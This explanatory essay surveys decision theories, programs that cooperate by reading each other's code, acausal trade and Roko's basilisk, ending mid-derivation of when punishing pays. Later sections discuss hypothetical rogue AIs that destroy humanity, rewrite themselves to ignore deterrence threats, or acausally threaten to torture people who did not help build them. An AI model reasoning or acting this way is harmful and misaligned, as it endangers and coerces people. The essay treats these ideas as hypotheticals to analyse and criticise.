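Chewing is better in both rows, but it is bad news because people who chew are more likely to have the gene, so it seems to be the wrong choice under EDT. (Some evidential theorists reply that your craving for gum is already evidence of the gene, and choosing to chew adds none.) A gene contains no model of your decision, so the TDT diagram has no arrow from your computation to the gene. Changing the computation's output doesn't change your chance of having the gene, so chewing is the right choice under TDT. The presence or absence of that arrow is the difference between the two kinds of case that Nozick had challenged one-boxers to find.

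In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky claimed that TDT solved 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. A commenter answered with a game that TDT seems to lose. Omega has some TDT programs and asks you to submit a program. Each of Omega's programs plays one prisoner's dilemma, with even odds of facing your program or another TDT program. Each has your program's code but no information about which opponent it faces. Each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing.

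If you submit a CDT program, Omega's programs have an expected payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. Your program defects and earns you 6, compared with the 5 you would have earned with a TDT program. Yudkowsky replied that he had made his claim only for games in which the other side responds to your decision itself, whereas these programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs. He also wondered whether Omega's programs might commit to defecting against anyone who submitted a CDT program. He did not know how to decide who "acts first" in such a standoff and listed this as an open problem.

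### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, puts the reader in the position of a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that calls S, possibly in several places, and may also contain other routines whose output is logically tied to S's.

For each possible output, S estimates how the larger program would run if S returned that output on input X. It then picks the output that leads to the best results on average. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as:

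value of Y = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is one possible history of all the programs that S cares about, U is how good that history is, and M is the probability of the history if S answers X with Y.

S is "updateless" because it never lowers the probability of histories that its observations seem to rule out. Dai illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging, written as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If the AI pays when the coin falls against it, it ends that history with nothing and the other with $10,100, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. Paying gives the higher average, so the AI pays even after seeing the coin fall against it.

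S can still learn. Dai also has it predict the colours of balls drawn one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Its best prediction is the share of red balls still in the urn, as in ordinary probability theory, because the answer it gives after a run of draws matters only in histories where that run occurred. Updating and not updating lead to different choices only when someone, such as Omega, responds to what S would have done in another history.

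The first version had a flaw. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays both only if one says A and the other says B. A program that looks for the best answer to "1" and separately for the best answer to "2" has no reason to prefer either letter in either case. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy f, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and then looks up the entry for the input it received:

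value of f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

This is also how Hofstadter's players solved the Platonia dilemma with a twenty-sided die.

| Theory | What you vary when comparing options | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Your physical act | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT | The news that you have acted | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
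| TDT | The output of your computation, given what you have seen | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| UDT | Your policy, weighed by the original odds | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

A TDT agent refuses in the last column because it takes the result of the coin toss as given before comparing outputs. UDT produces the result its designers wanted, but the hardest part of the calculation is left to M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition" and did not specify. He also left open how to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

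### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated this family of theories for academic philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their theory, FDT, an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. The theory rests on what they call subjunctive dependence. For example, two calculators working on the same sum both depend on its answer, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe. If both are pink, their colours are merely correlated, because buying a green one here would not have changed the colour of the other.

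Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories so that the differences are easy to see. Each agent picks the act a for which the expected value is highest:

EDT: E(V | x, act = a)

CDT: E(V | x, do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and "do" means surgery on a graph G. CDT's graph contains only causal arrows, while FDT's also contains arrows from mathematical facts, including the output of FDT, to whatever depends on them.

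The position of x also matters. EDT and CDT agents first update their probabilities on what they have seen, while an FDT agent uses x only to select which output to vary and keeps its original probabilities. Under this formula, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and pays in the counterfactual mugging, which makes FDT closer to UDT than to TDT. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes TDT as replaced by FDT.

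The formula requires a graph that nobody knows how to draw in general. If your decision function outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so "suppose it had output two boxes" is like "suppose 6288 + 1048 were not 7336". Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares considered supposing instead that you ran a different function, but the predictor has modelled the one you actually run, so you would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. They regard this as a technical gap. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be a necessary truth.

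*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, presents one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. Proof search has not given FDT a general foundation, but it has produced theorems about programs that can read each other's source code.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither writer would gain by replacing their own. Two programs that always defect form one such equilibrium, but there are others that are better for both writers.

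The simplest program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate in return. But it is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant difference, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other.

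A program might instead simulate its opponent and copy the result. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. FairBot avoids this regress by searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both outcomes look consistent. Each might cooperate because the other does, or each might find no proof and defect. The logician Martin Löb's theorem settles it. The theorem says that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. The argument for cooperation, first worked out by Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows:

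1. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 2 both are true.
4. Step 3 follows from the code of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
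5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem can seem to prove a sentence φ from too weak an assumption. Its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". If L is provable, the system can prove both "if L is provable, then φ" and "L is provable", so it can prove φ. The theorem assumes that if φ is provable, then φ is true, so φ is true. Thus if L is provable, then φ is true, which is equivalent to L. The system can follow the same reasoning, so it proves L, and then φ.

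The two programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that runs in limited time, checking only proofs up to some large enough length, also cooperates with itself.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when defecting would pay $5 instead of $3 in Hofstadter's version of the game. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second test requires an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot could not rule out that FairBot might find a faulty proof and cooperate with the defector.

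| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same program, rewritten | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one such program is the best, but ran into several obstacles. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the FairBot argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If one programmer switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot will defect too, and that programmer will earn $1 instead of $3.

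These theorems support Hofstadter's hope that one-shot cooperation can be rational, but they don't favour FDT over CDT. A causal theorist could submit FairBot too, because the opponent will read the code, which will affect what the opponent does. The programs also have far better information about each other than Hofstadter's twenty friends had.

### What philosophers object to

Few academic decision theorists have taken up FDT or criticised it in public. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) includes parts of a referee report he wrote for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

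His technical complaint concerns counterpossibles. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty" and "if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would contain a million" both count as true. The theory needs a way to make the first true and the second false. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If not, the agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

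His best-known counterexample is Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. But he already exists, so having children only makes him miserable. A follower of CDT in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

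MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, asks what determines whether two systems run the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows negative numbers without a minus sign and positive numbers with one. It might be running a different function, or the same function but writing numbers differently. If the answer depends only on our interpretation, then FDT's recommendations may as well.

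UDT's founding post contains part of an answer. In it, Dai counted any program whose output is logically tied to yours, such as one that always returns the first digit of your answer. A calculator with its signs reversed is tied to ours in the same way. This answer works less well for two people who reason alike on some points and differently on others. Yudkowsky had already listed uncertain correlations between computations among the unfinished parts of TDT.

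In MacAskill's other example, Bomb, you must take one of two boxes. Left contains a visible bomb that will certainly kill you if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in Left because it expected you to take Right, and would have left the box empty if it had expected you to take Left. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example. FDT recommends taking Left, even though doing so will kill you.

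The reasoning is the same as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before the prediction, a plan to take Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you, while a plan to take Right almost always costs $100. The first plan is better unless avoiding death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you. But once you see the bomb, you know that either the predictor has made its rare mistake or you are about to depart from your plan, and you can save your life for $100.

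### The defence of FDT

Defenders accept the verdict in Bomb but deny that it refutes the theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the person facing the bomb is carrying out a commitment to the policy that was best for them before the prediction, and that a commitment is valuable because you keep it even when it harms you. Yudkowsky and Soares had similarly argued that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to behave as though you had already done so. They call a theory rational only if it recommends its own use, a requirement that some causal theorists, including Joyce, reject.

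Readers of Schwarz's post objected that his cases were either impossible or very rare. If a predictor never makes mistakes, a committed two-boxer never sees the million, so it makes no sense to credit CDT with the extra $1,000. If it sometimes makes mistakes, FDT does better more often than CDT does. One reader applied this to Procreation. The man's father and grandfather must have had the same reason to have children, but the chain has to start with an ancestor who had no such reason.

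Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who can err, and a father who probably but not certainly followed the same theory. He agreed that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. But he judged a theory by how well it does in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he thought CDT usually does better by that test. He admitted he could not prove it was the right test. He also questioned whether agents need FDT to cooperate. A causal theorist who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate in the twin dilemma, and someone proud enough to hate giving in will resist threats. He said that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about others.

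Schwarz's suggestion covers many human cases, but it changes what the agent wants and does not make anyone take one box. The disagreement over the boxes is about whether a decision theory should evaluate acts or policies. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog insists in the more recent *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that decision theory is about which choices are wise, and that which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI are separate questions. A defender of functional decision theory, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay, called this an attempt to win by definition.

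FDT has since appeared in a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT and argue that FDT handles them all. In one of them the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act would do better in every state of the world. The title refers to a puzzle in which Death has already predicted which of two cities you will go to, so each time you settle on one, CDT tells you to go to the other. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between FDT agents and followers of other theories and reported that FDT did well. Such a simulation bears on which dispositions spread under given conditions, and Schwarz had already granted that FDT might win that kind of contest.

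### Testing language models

Researchers have also begun to ask which decision theory language models favour. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, one of the two researchers who collected polls on Newcomb's problem, and several co-authors released DTBench, a dataset of Newcomblike questions. One part measures attitudes with 130 questions, and researchers can score each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. One question states that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, then asks whether, given this information, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

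In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), Oesterheld and his co-authors tested whether training a model on Newcomblike games would make it favour CDT in general. They used Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, and told it that it was playing against another instance of itself. In one of the 32 scenarios, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

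If each instance cooperates with probability p, its expected score is p, so the best policy is to always cooperate. But the training method favored defection. The researchers sampled the model's answers in groups of 16, scored each answer by how well it would do against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. If a share c of the opponents cooperate, a cooperator scores 2c − 1 and a defector scores 2c. Because defectors always score 1 point more, training strengthens defection until every instance defects and scores 0. The scoring rule builds in the causal theorist's assumption that your act doesn't change the other player's.

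Training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Before training, most of Kimi's answers against CDT had favoured FDT or UDT rather than EDT. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples, but those answers do not show how either model would act in a Newcomblike problem.

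The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to produce, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that copy the twin dilemma so directly. The change in Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it did so in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training.

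## The idea of trade without contact, before July 2010

When you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you can count on the copy to do what you do, but you can't count on that with strangers who want different things. Between 2006 and 2010, a few writers argued that self-interested strangers could still help each other without any contact, an idea that people on LessWrong came to call acausal trade.

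### Drescher's acausal self-interest

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He argued that you can't cause the other player to cooperate, but your cooperating entails that they cooperate too if you are both working out the right answer to the same problem. Drescher called this reason for cooperating "acausal self-interest". He associated causal self-interest with the question "What's in it for me?" and acausal self-interest with "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" The second question is close to the Golden Rule and to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells you to act only on rules you could want everyone to follow.

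So far this is much like Hofstadter's superrationality. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Drescher added that the person you help need not be the person who helps you, because your decision about one stranger may mirror another stranger's decision about you. He thought this reason to help holds even if the second stranger never learns what you did, and even if you already know that stranger has helped you. The last case resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where he would also leave the $1,000 behind.

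Drescher chose payoffs that favour his conclusion. In his version of the dilemma, two cooperators get $99 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the other player gets nothing. An evidential theorist would cooperate if the players were more than 50.5% likely to make the same choice, compared with 71% under Hofstadter's payoffs. Drescher admitted that he was relying on intuition rather than a formal theory, and that real players may rarely be as alike as his argument requires. His players also all want the same thing, money.

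### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson asked the readers of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other radical technologies, how they could deter a hostile AI that did not yet exist. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally build a rogue AI whose only goal is to perform a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

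In 2007, Nelson proposed making a public promise about what he would do if a friendly AI were built. He would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that people might have built instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished C. If it reformed, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read about the promise on the internet and would be unable to tell whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson also suggested a vaguer promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as if he had made that one.

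The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar threat against a human being in 2004, as Nelson (2007) acknowledged in *Adam Elga on deterrence*. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

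On the same blog, Nelson gave the AI's options numerical values. Taking over without regard for people is worth 1 to the AI, and taking over but leaving them free to live well is worth 0.999. An AI that attacks people inside the simulation gets 0. If s is the probability that it is in the simulation, attacking is worth 1 − s on average, so it should spare people whenever s is above 0.001. Nelson applied this to a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Ten extra bits divide the probability by about 1,000, so the threat works as long as "I am in the simulation" takes at most about ten more bits to express than "I am in the real world".

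Nelson listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, its makers might program it to assume its world was real, or its goals might concern only things outside any simulation. He thought the plan would probably not work but might be worth trying, given the stakes. He also said that no human would accept such an argument, but he hoped an AI might reason differently.

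A later LessWrong discussion, *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage*, raised more problems. One was that the friendly AI could not simulate every rogue AI that people might have built. A commenter answered that a random sample would be enough. Another replied that there are so many things a rogue AI might want to calculate that any particular AI should think itself unlikely to be in the sample. But a rare goal is just as rare among real rogue AIs, so if the sample is representative, rarity does not change the odds that an AI with that goal is simulated rather than real.

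Two other objections are more serious. An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible has nothing to gain inside a simulation, so the threat works only on AIs whose goals can be achieved there, such as finishing a calculation. And if detailed simulations require too many resources, the friendly AI can't keep its promise, and the rogue AI may be able to work that out.

Another commenter suggested that a rogue AI would rewrite itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. Someone replied by working out when this would benefit the AI. With Nelson's numbers, an AI that ignores the threat gets 1 if the AI is real and 0 if it is simulated, so it should rewrite itself only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is real. An AI that confident would attack even without rewriting itself, so rewriting gains it nothing, provided that the friendly AI also punishes copies that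 have rewritten themselves.

Nelson's plan required no new decision theory, because an AI that might be in the simulation can cause its own reward or punishment. The threat could therefore sway even a causal decision theorist. Other participants then reworked his one-sided threat into cooperation, in which rogue and friendly AIs would simulate one another and each give the other something it wanted.

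### Possible worlds that trade

The idea came up again in 2009 in a LessWrong post, *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, about a rule in the standard theory of rational preference. Under this rule, what you prefer in one possible world should not depend on what happens in other possible worlds, since only one of them is real. The post argued that the rule makes no sense for someone who is unsure which of several copies they are. Suppose there are two vaccines, and you want at least one of you and your clone to get a vaccine that works. Which one you prefer for yourself depends on which one your clone gets.

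Vladimir Nesov, who had posted the counterfactual mugging that March, replied that the rule fails for every kind of uncertainty because "possible worlds can trade with each other". The post's author drew a "fairly radical" implication from this: all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in every possible world should adopt one compromise between all their preferences.

Nesov agreed, and gave an example for which he partly credited Nelson. An AI that wants only paperclips wipes out humanity, then later realises that people might have built a friendly AI instead. It gives up a share of its resources to restore humanity from whatever information remains, because the friendly AI would have made some paperclips in return if people had built it. Unlike Nelson's rogue AI, this one need not suspect that it is in a simulation. It gives up the resources for the same reason that a follower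 of updateless decision theory pays Omega after the coin falls tails.

One commenter asked why the paperclip AI should pick human values out of the vast number of values another AI might have had. Nesov answered that each set of values counts roughly in proportion to the chance that people could have launched an AI with those values. The paperclip AI does not care about the values themselves, only about whether such an AI would help it in return. Someone else asked where these probabilities come from, since humanity itself looks improbable if you go back far enough. Nesov thought a shared recent history would make some trades clear enough to carry out, but he had no method for calculating them. Another participant asked for a mathematical problem that would show "any nontrivial application whatsoever", and Nesov replied that the work was still in progress.

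People in this thread spoke of "counterfactual trade". The earliest firmly dated use of "acausal trade" appears to be in Yudkowsky's reply to Roko in July 2010. He didn't explain the phrase, which suggests that regulars already knew it, so there may well be earlier uses. According to EA Forum's *Acausal trade*, which calls the idea "speculative", a reference article followed on 12 March 2012. When the LessWrong team republished the article in *Gems from the Wiki*, they credited Joshua Fox with most of the work. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines the idea as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents may have no way to communicate or affect each other, and no direct evidence that the other exists.

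### How the exchange works

Suppose agent A wants as much music as possible to exist, and agent B wants as many gardens as possible to exist, and neither cares where. They live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. A's surroundings suit gardening, so A can produce either 4 pieces of music or 10 gardens. B can produce either 4 gardens or 10 pieces of music.

| | B makes music | B makes gardens |
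|---|---|---|
| A makes gardens | 10 pieces of music, 10 gardens | No music, 14 gardens |
| A makes music | 14 pieces of music, no gardens | 4 pieces of music, 4 gardens |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 4 more pieces of music by making music, and B is in the same position with gardens. If both reason that way, each ends up with 4 of what it wants. They could have had 10. They could reach the better result as follows:

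1. A works out that an agent like B probably exists, what it wants and what it can make.
2. A models how B decides, and concludes that B will make music only if B expects A to make gardens.
3. B's expectation comes from its own model of A, so the amount of music B makes depends on A's policy.
4. A therefore adopts the policy of making gardens for an agent that would make music in return.
5. B has gone through the same reasoning about A. Both act, and neither ever finds out whether the other did.

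Step 2 could lead to an infinite regress, since A's model of B contains B's model of A, and so on. *Acausal normalcy*, a later post, points out that agents can avoid this by writing arguments or proofs about each other, as FairBot does.

A does not have to be certain about B. Suppose B makes music with probability r if A makes gardens, and with probability e if A does not. Making gardens then gives A an average of 10r pieces of music, and making music gives it 4 + 10e. Gardens are the better choice only if r − e is greater than 0.4. If B would make music whatever A does, or would never make any, A should make its own music. A must also multiply r − e by the probability that B exists, so the trade can't be worthwhile if that probability is below 40%.

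The example in the 2009 thread had the same structure, but a coin toss decided which of the two agents would ever exist, so the averages are half as large. Before the toss, each agent can expect 2 units of what it wants if both would serve themselves, and 5 if each would serve the other. After the toss, an agent that serves the other gives up some of what it wants for a partner that will never exist.

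One participant objected that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world without B. The reply was that people do care about worlds they don't exist in. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if everyone else would be tortured forever after their death. So an agent can care about places it will never see, but not every agent does. If A wanted only to hear music, B would have nothing to offer it.

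### Who could trade this way

An acausal trade is possible only if each agent knows enough about the other, each agent's choice depends on its model of the other, both stand to gain, and each has reason to think the other will not cheat.

Two programs can meet all of these if they have each other's source code. When FairBot plays against FairBot, the code gives each program the information it needs, the payoffs give both something to gain, and a proof that the other will cooperate determines each program's move and rules out cheating. But somebody had to give each program the other's code. Programs in separate universes would have to guess which programs exist elsewhere, which is much harder than proving something about code they already have.

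Two humans know a good deal about each other because both are human, and they often have something to exchange, but they are much worse at making one person's choice depend on the other's. Most people decide whether to help a stranger based on habit, kindness or fear of being found out, and would decide the same way whatever the stranger's policy was. The musician and the gardener need a difference of 40 percentage points. Nobody has shown that two people who have never met can achieve anything like that, and neither person can check whether the other is cheating.

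People who can meet can also rely on contracts and reputations. *Acausal Trade*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes a dilemma played against a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will deal with afterwards, from one played against a copy in another universe. It calls only the second "fully" acausal trade.

A superintelligence might predict a person accurately from records, but the person can only guess how it will decide. The person would make the same guess whether or not the machine intended to repay a favour, so the machine gains nothing by repaying it and the person has no good reason to expect repayment. People also have little to offer a superintelligence that already controls the world, though before it is built they can affect whether it will exist and what goals it will have. Nelson addressed the gap in knowledge by leaving the modelling to a friendly AI. The people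 in his plan only had to make a promise and keep it, while the two AIs did the predicting.

### Superrationality, coordination and backward causation

Superrational players don't have to bargain, because they face the same payoffs and the same reasoning gives them all the same answer. Agents with different values must also settle on terms. If A devotes a share a of its effort to gardens and B devotes a share b of its effort to music, both gain as long as neither share is more than 2.5 times the other. Each would like the other to do more, but they can't discuss it. Equal shares look natural here only because the numbers are symmetrical.

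The 2009 post asked whether some rule for combining preferences was so "uniquely fair or obvious" that everyone could adopt it without discussion. Nesov answered in part that no group of agents should be able to do better by cooperating only among themselves. For two agents, this requires only that both gain, so it doesn't determine which of the mutually beneficial deals they should choose. The two terms overlap in later writing. Oesterheld, for example, calls it superrational to cooperate with distant civilisations by taking their values into account.

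Ordinary tacit coordination is easier to justify than acausal trade. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a place, so each goes where they expect the other to go. If one is confident that the other is at Grand Central Station, going there is rational even under causal decision theory. In an acausal trade, however, if A is confident that B is making music, A should stop gardening under causal decision theory.

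Acausal trade also does not require anything to affect the past. In his 2009 talk, Drescher defined a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. If the universe is deterministic, its state a billion years ago had that property if he raises his hand now, and lacked it if he lowers his hand. He has a choice about which is true, but his choice does not cause or change anything in the past. A's choice to make gardens is related to B's music in the same way, except that the link runs through B's model of A and is only as reliable as that model.

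## What Roko argued in July 2010, and whether the argument works

An agent that can make an offer to a distant agent that models it can also threaten that agent. Stuart Armstrong described this "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong in March 2010 as a consequence of timeless decision theory, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki often hostile to LessWrong. Four months later Roko, a prolific and respected LessWrong user and then an intern at the Singularity Institute, applied the idea to the benevolent AI the institute hoped to see built.

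### The altruist's burden and the lottery ticket

Roko's post of 23 July 2010 followed one from the day before, "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". That post was about people who devote themselves to reducing existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Such people feel they should give everything to the cause, and their families may resent it. Roko mentioned somebody "vitally important" in the field whose partner was pressing them to do less.

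In the second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", Roko raised a worse worry about the case where everything goes well and a single benevolent superintelligence (a "singleton") ends up in charge of the world. He suggested that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all their disposable income. Donors who foresaw the policy would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely. He thought that an AI with the goal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might adopt this policy if it reasoned acausally. People who had ignored the problem would then enjoy a world of plenty, while many of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half, would live in hell.

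A frightened donor could respond by giving more, but Roko thought this would only make things worse, because people who respond to threats are worth threatening. He called the policy unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had already had nightmares about it.

Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and commit firmly, before the draw, to giving all the winnings to the cause. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on the site, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so some version of you would win. That version would become an enormous donor and fulfil your side of the bargain with the AI, while the others would lose only the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

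The trick doesn't work even if many-worlds is true. A commenter on a Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute article about a related scheme pointed out that dividing the world into branches does not raise the expected value of the future. Suppose a $2 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $100 million. The average donation across all branches is $1, half of what the buyer could have given directly. Unless one huge donation does far more good than many small ones, an AI that wants as much help as possible has no reason to accept lottery tickets instead of direct donations.

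### An argument against building the AI

One commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of more donations. "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," Roko replied. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would rule out negative incentives against people working to reduce existential risk.

Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, explains how later writers reversed Roko's argument. Roko claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who gave too little. He concluded that nobody should build it, but someone who accepts the claim could instead conclude that they had better donate. Bensinger found no example of anyone using the argument to raise money, although RationalWiki had introduced it as one used for that purpose.

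Retellings changed other details too. A MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), warned readers that they might now be in danger of "eternal torture". West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) repeats a version from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI threatens to copy your mind and torture the copy for billions of subjective years unless you help build it. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* expects punishment from "our digital overlords".

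| | Roko's post | Common retellings |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | A benevolent one, with CEV as its goal | A vengeful or tyrannical one |
| Its targets | People who knew about existential risk and gave too little | Anyone who has heard of the argument |
| The punishment | A "living hell" after the AI takes charge | Torture of a copy, for billions of years or for ever |
| What to do | Choose a different goal for the AI | Help to build it |

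### The six premises

The mechanism is easiest to see with two programs: Alice, who runs today, and Bob, who will run in the future. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. Alice has a copy of the code and is certain that somebody will run it. She therefore has a reason to pay, even though Bob does not exist yet and will never send her a message.

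Roko's argument puts informed donors in Alice's position and the future AI in Bob's. He thought that people who had considered the argument were in the most danger, because they were the ones best able to imagine how the AI would reason. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong would recognise, and RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions. Six are enough to test the argument:

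1. The AI gains by punishing people after the fact.
2. People can model the AI well enough for its real policy to affect what they do.
3. The AI cannot do as well by letting people believe the threat and never carrying it out.
4. A benevolent AI would make such a threat.
5. People care about what happens to the victim, even if the victim is only a simulated copy of them.
6. No other possible AI makes the opposite demand.

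### When punishing pays

Let h be the probability that an informed person helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and e the probability that the same person helps if its policy is to leave everybody alone. Each person who helps is worth b to the AI, and punishing each person who doesn't costs it c. Punishing is the better policy when:

(h − e) × b > (1 − h) × c

The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is the cost of punishing everyone who still refused.

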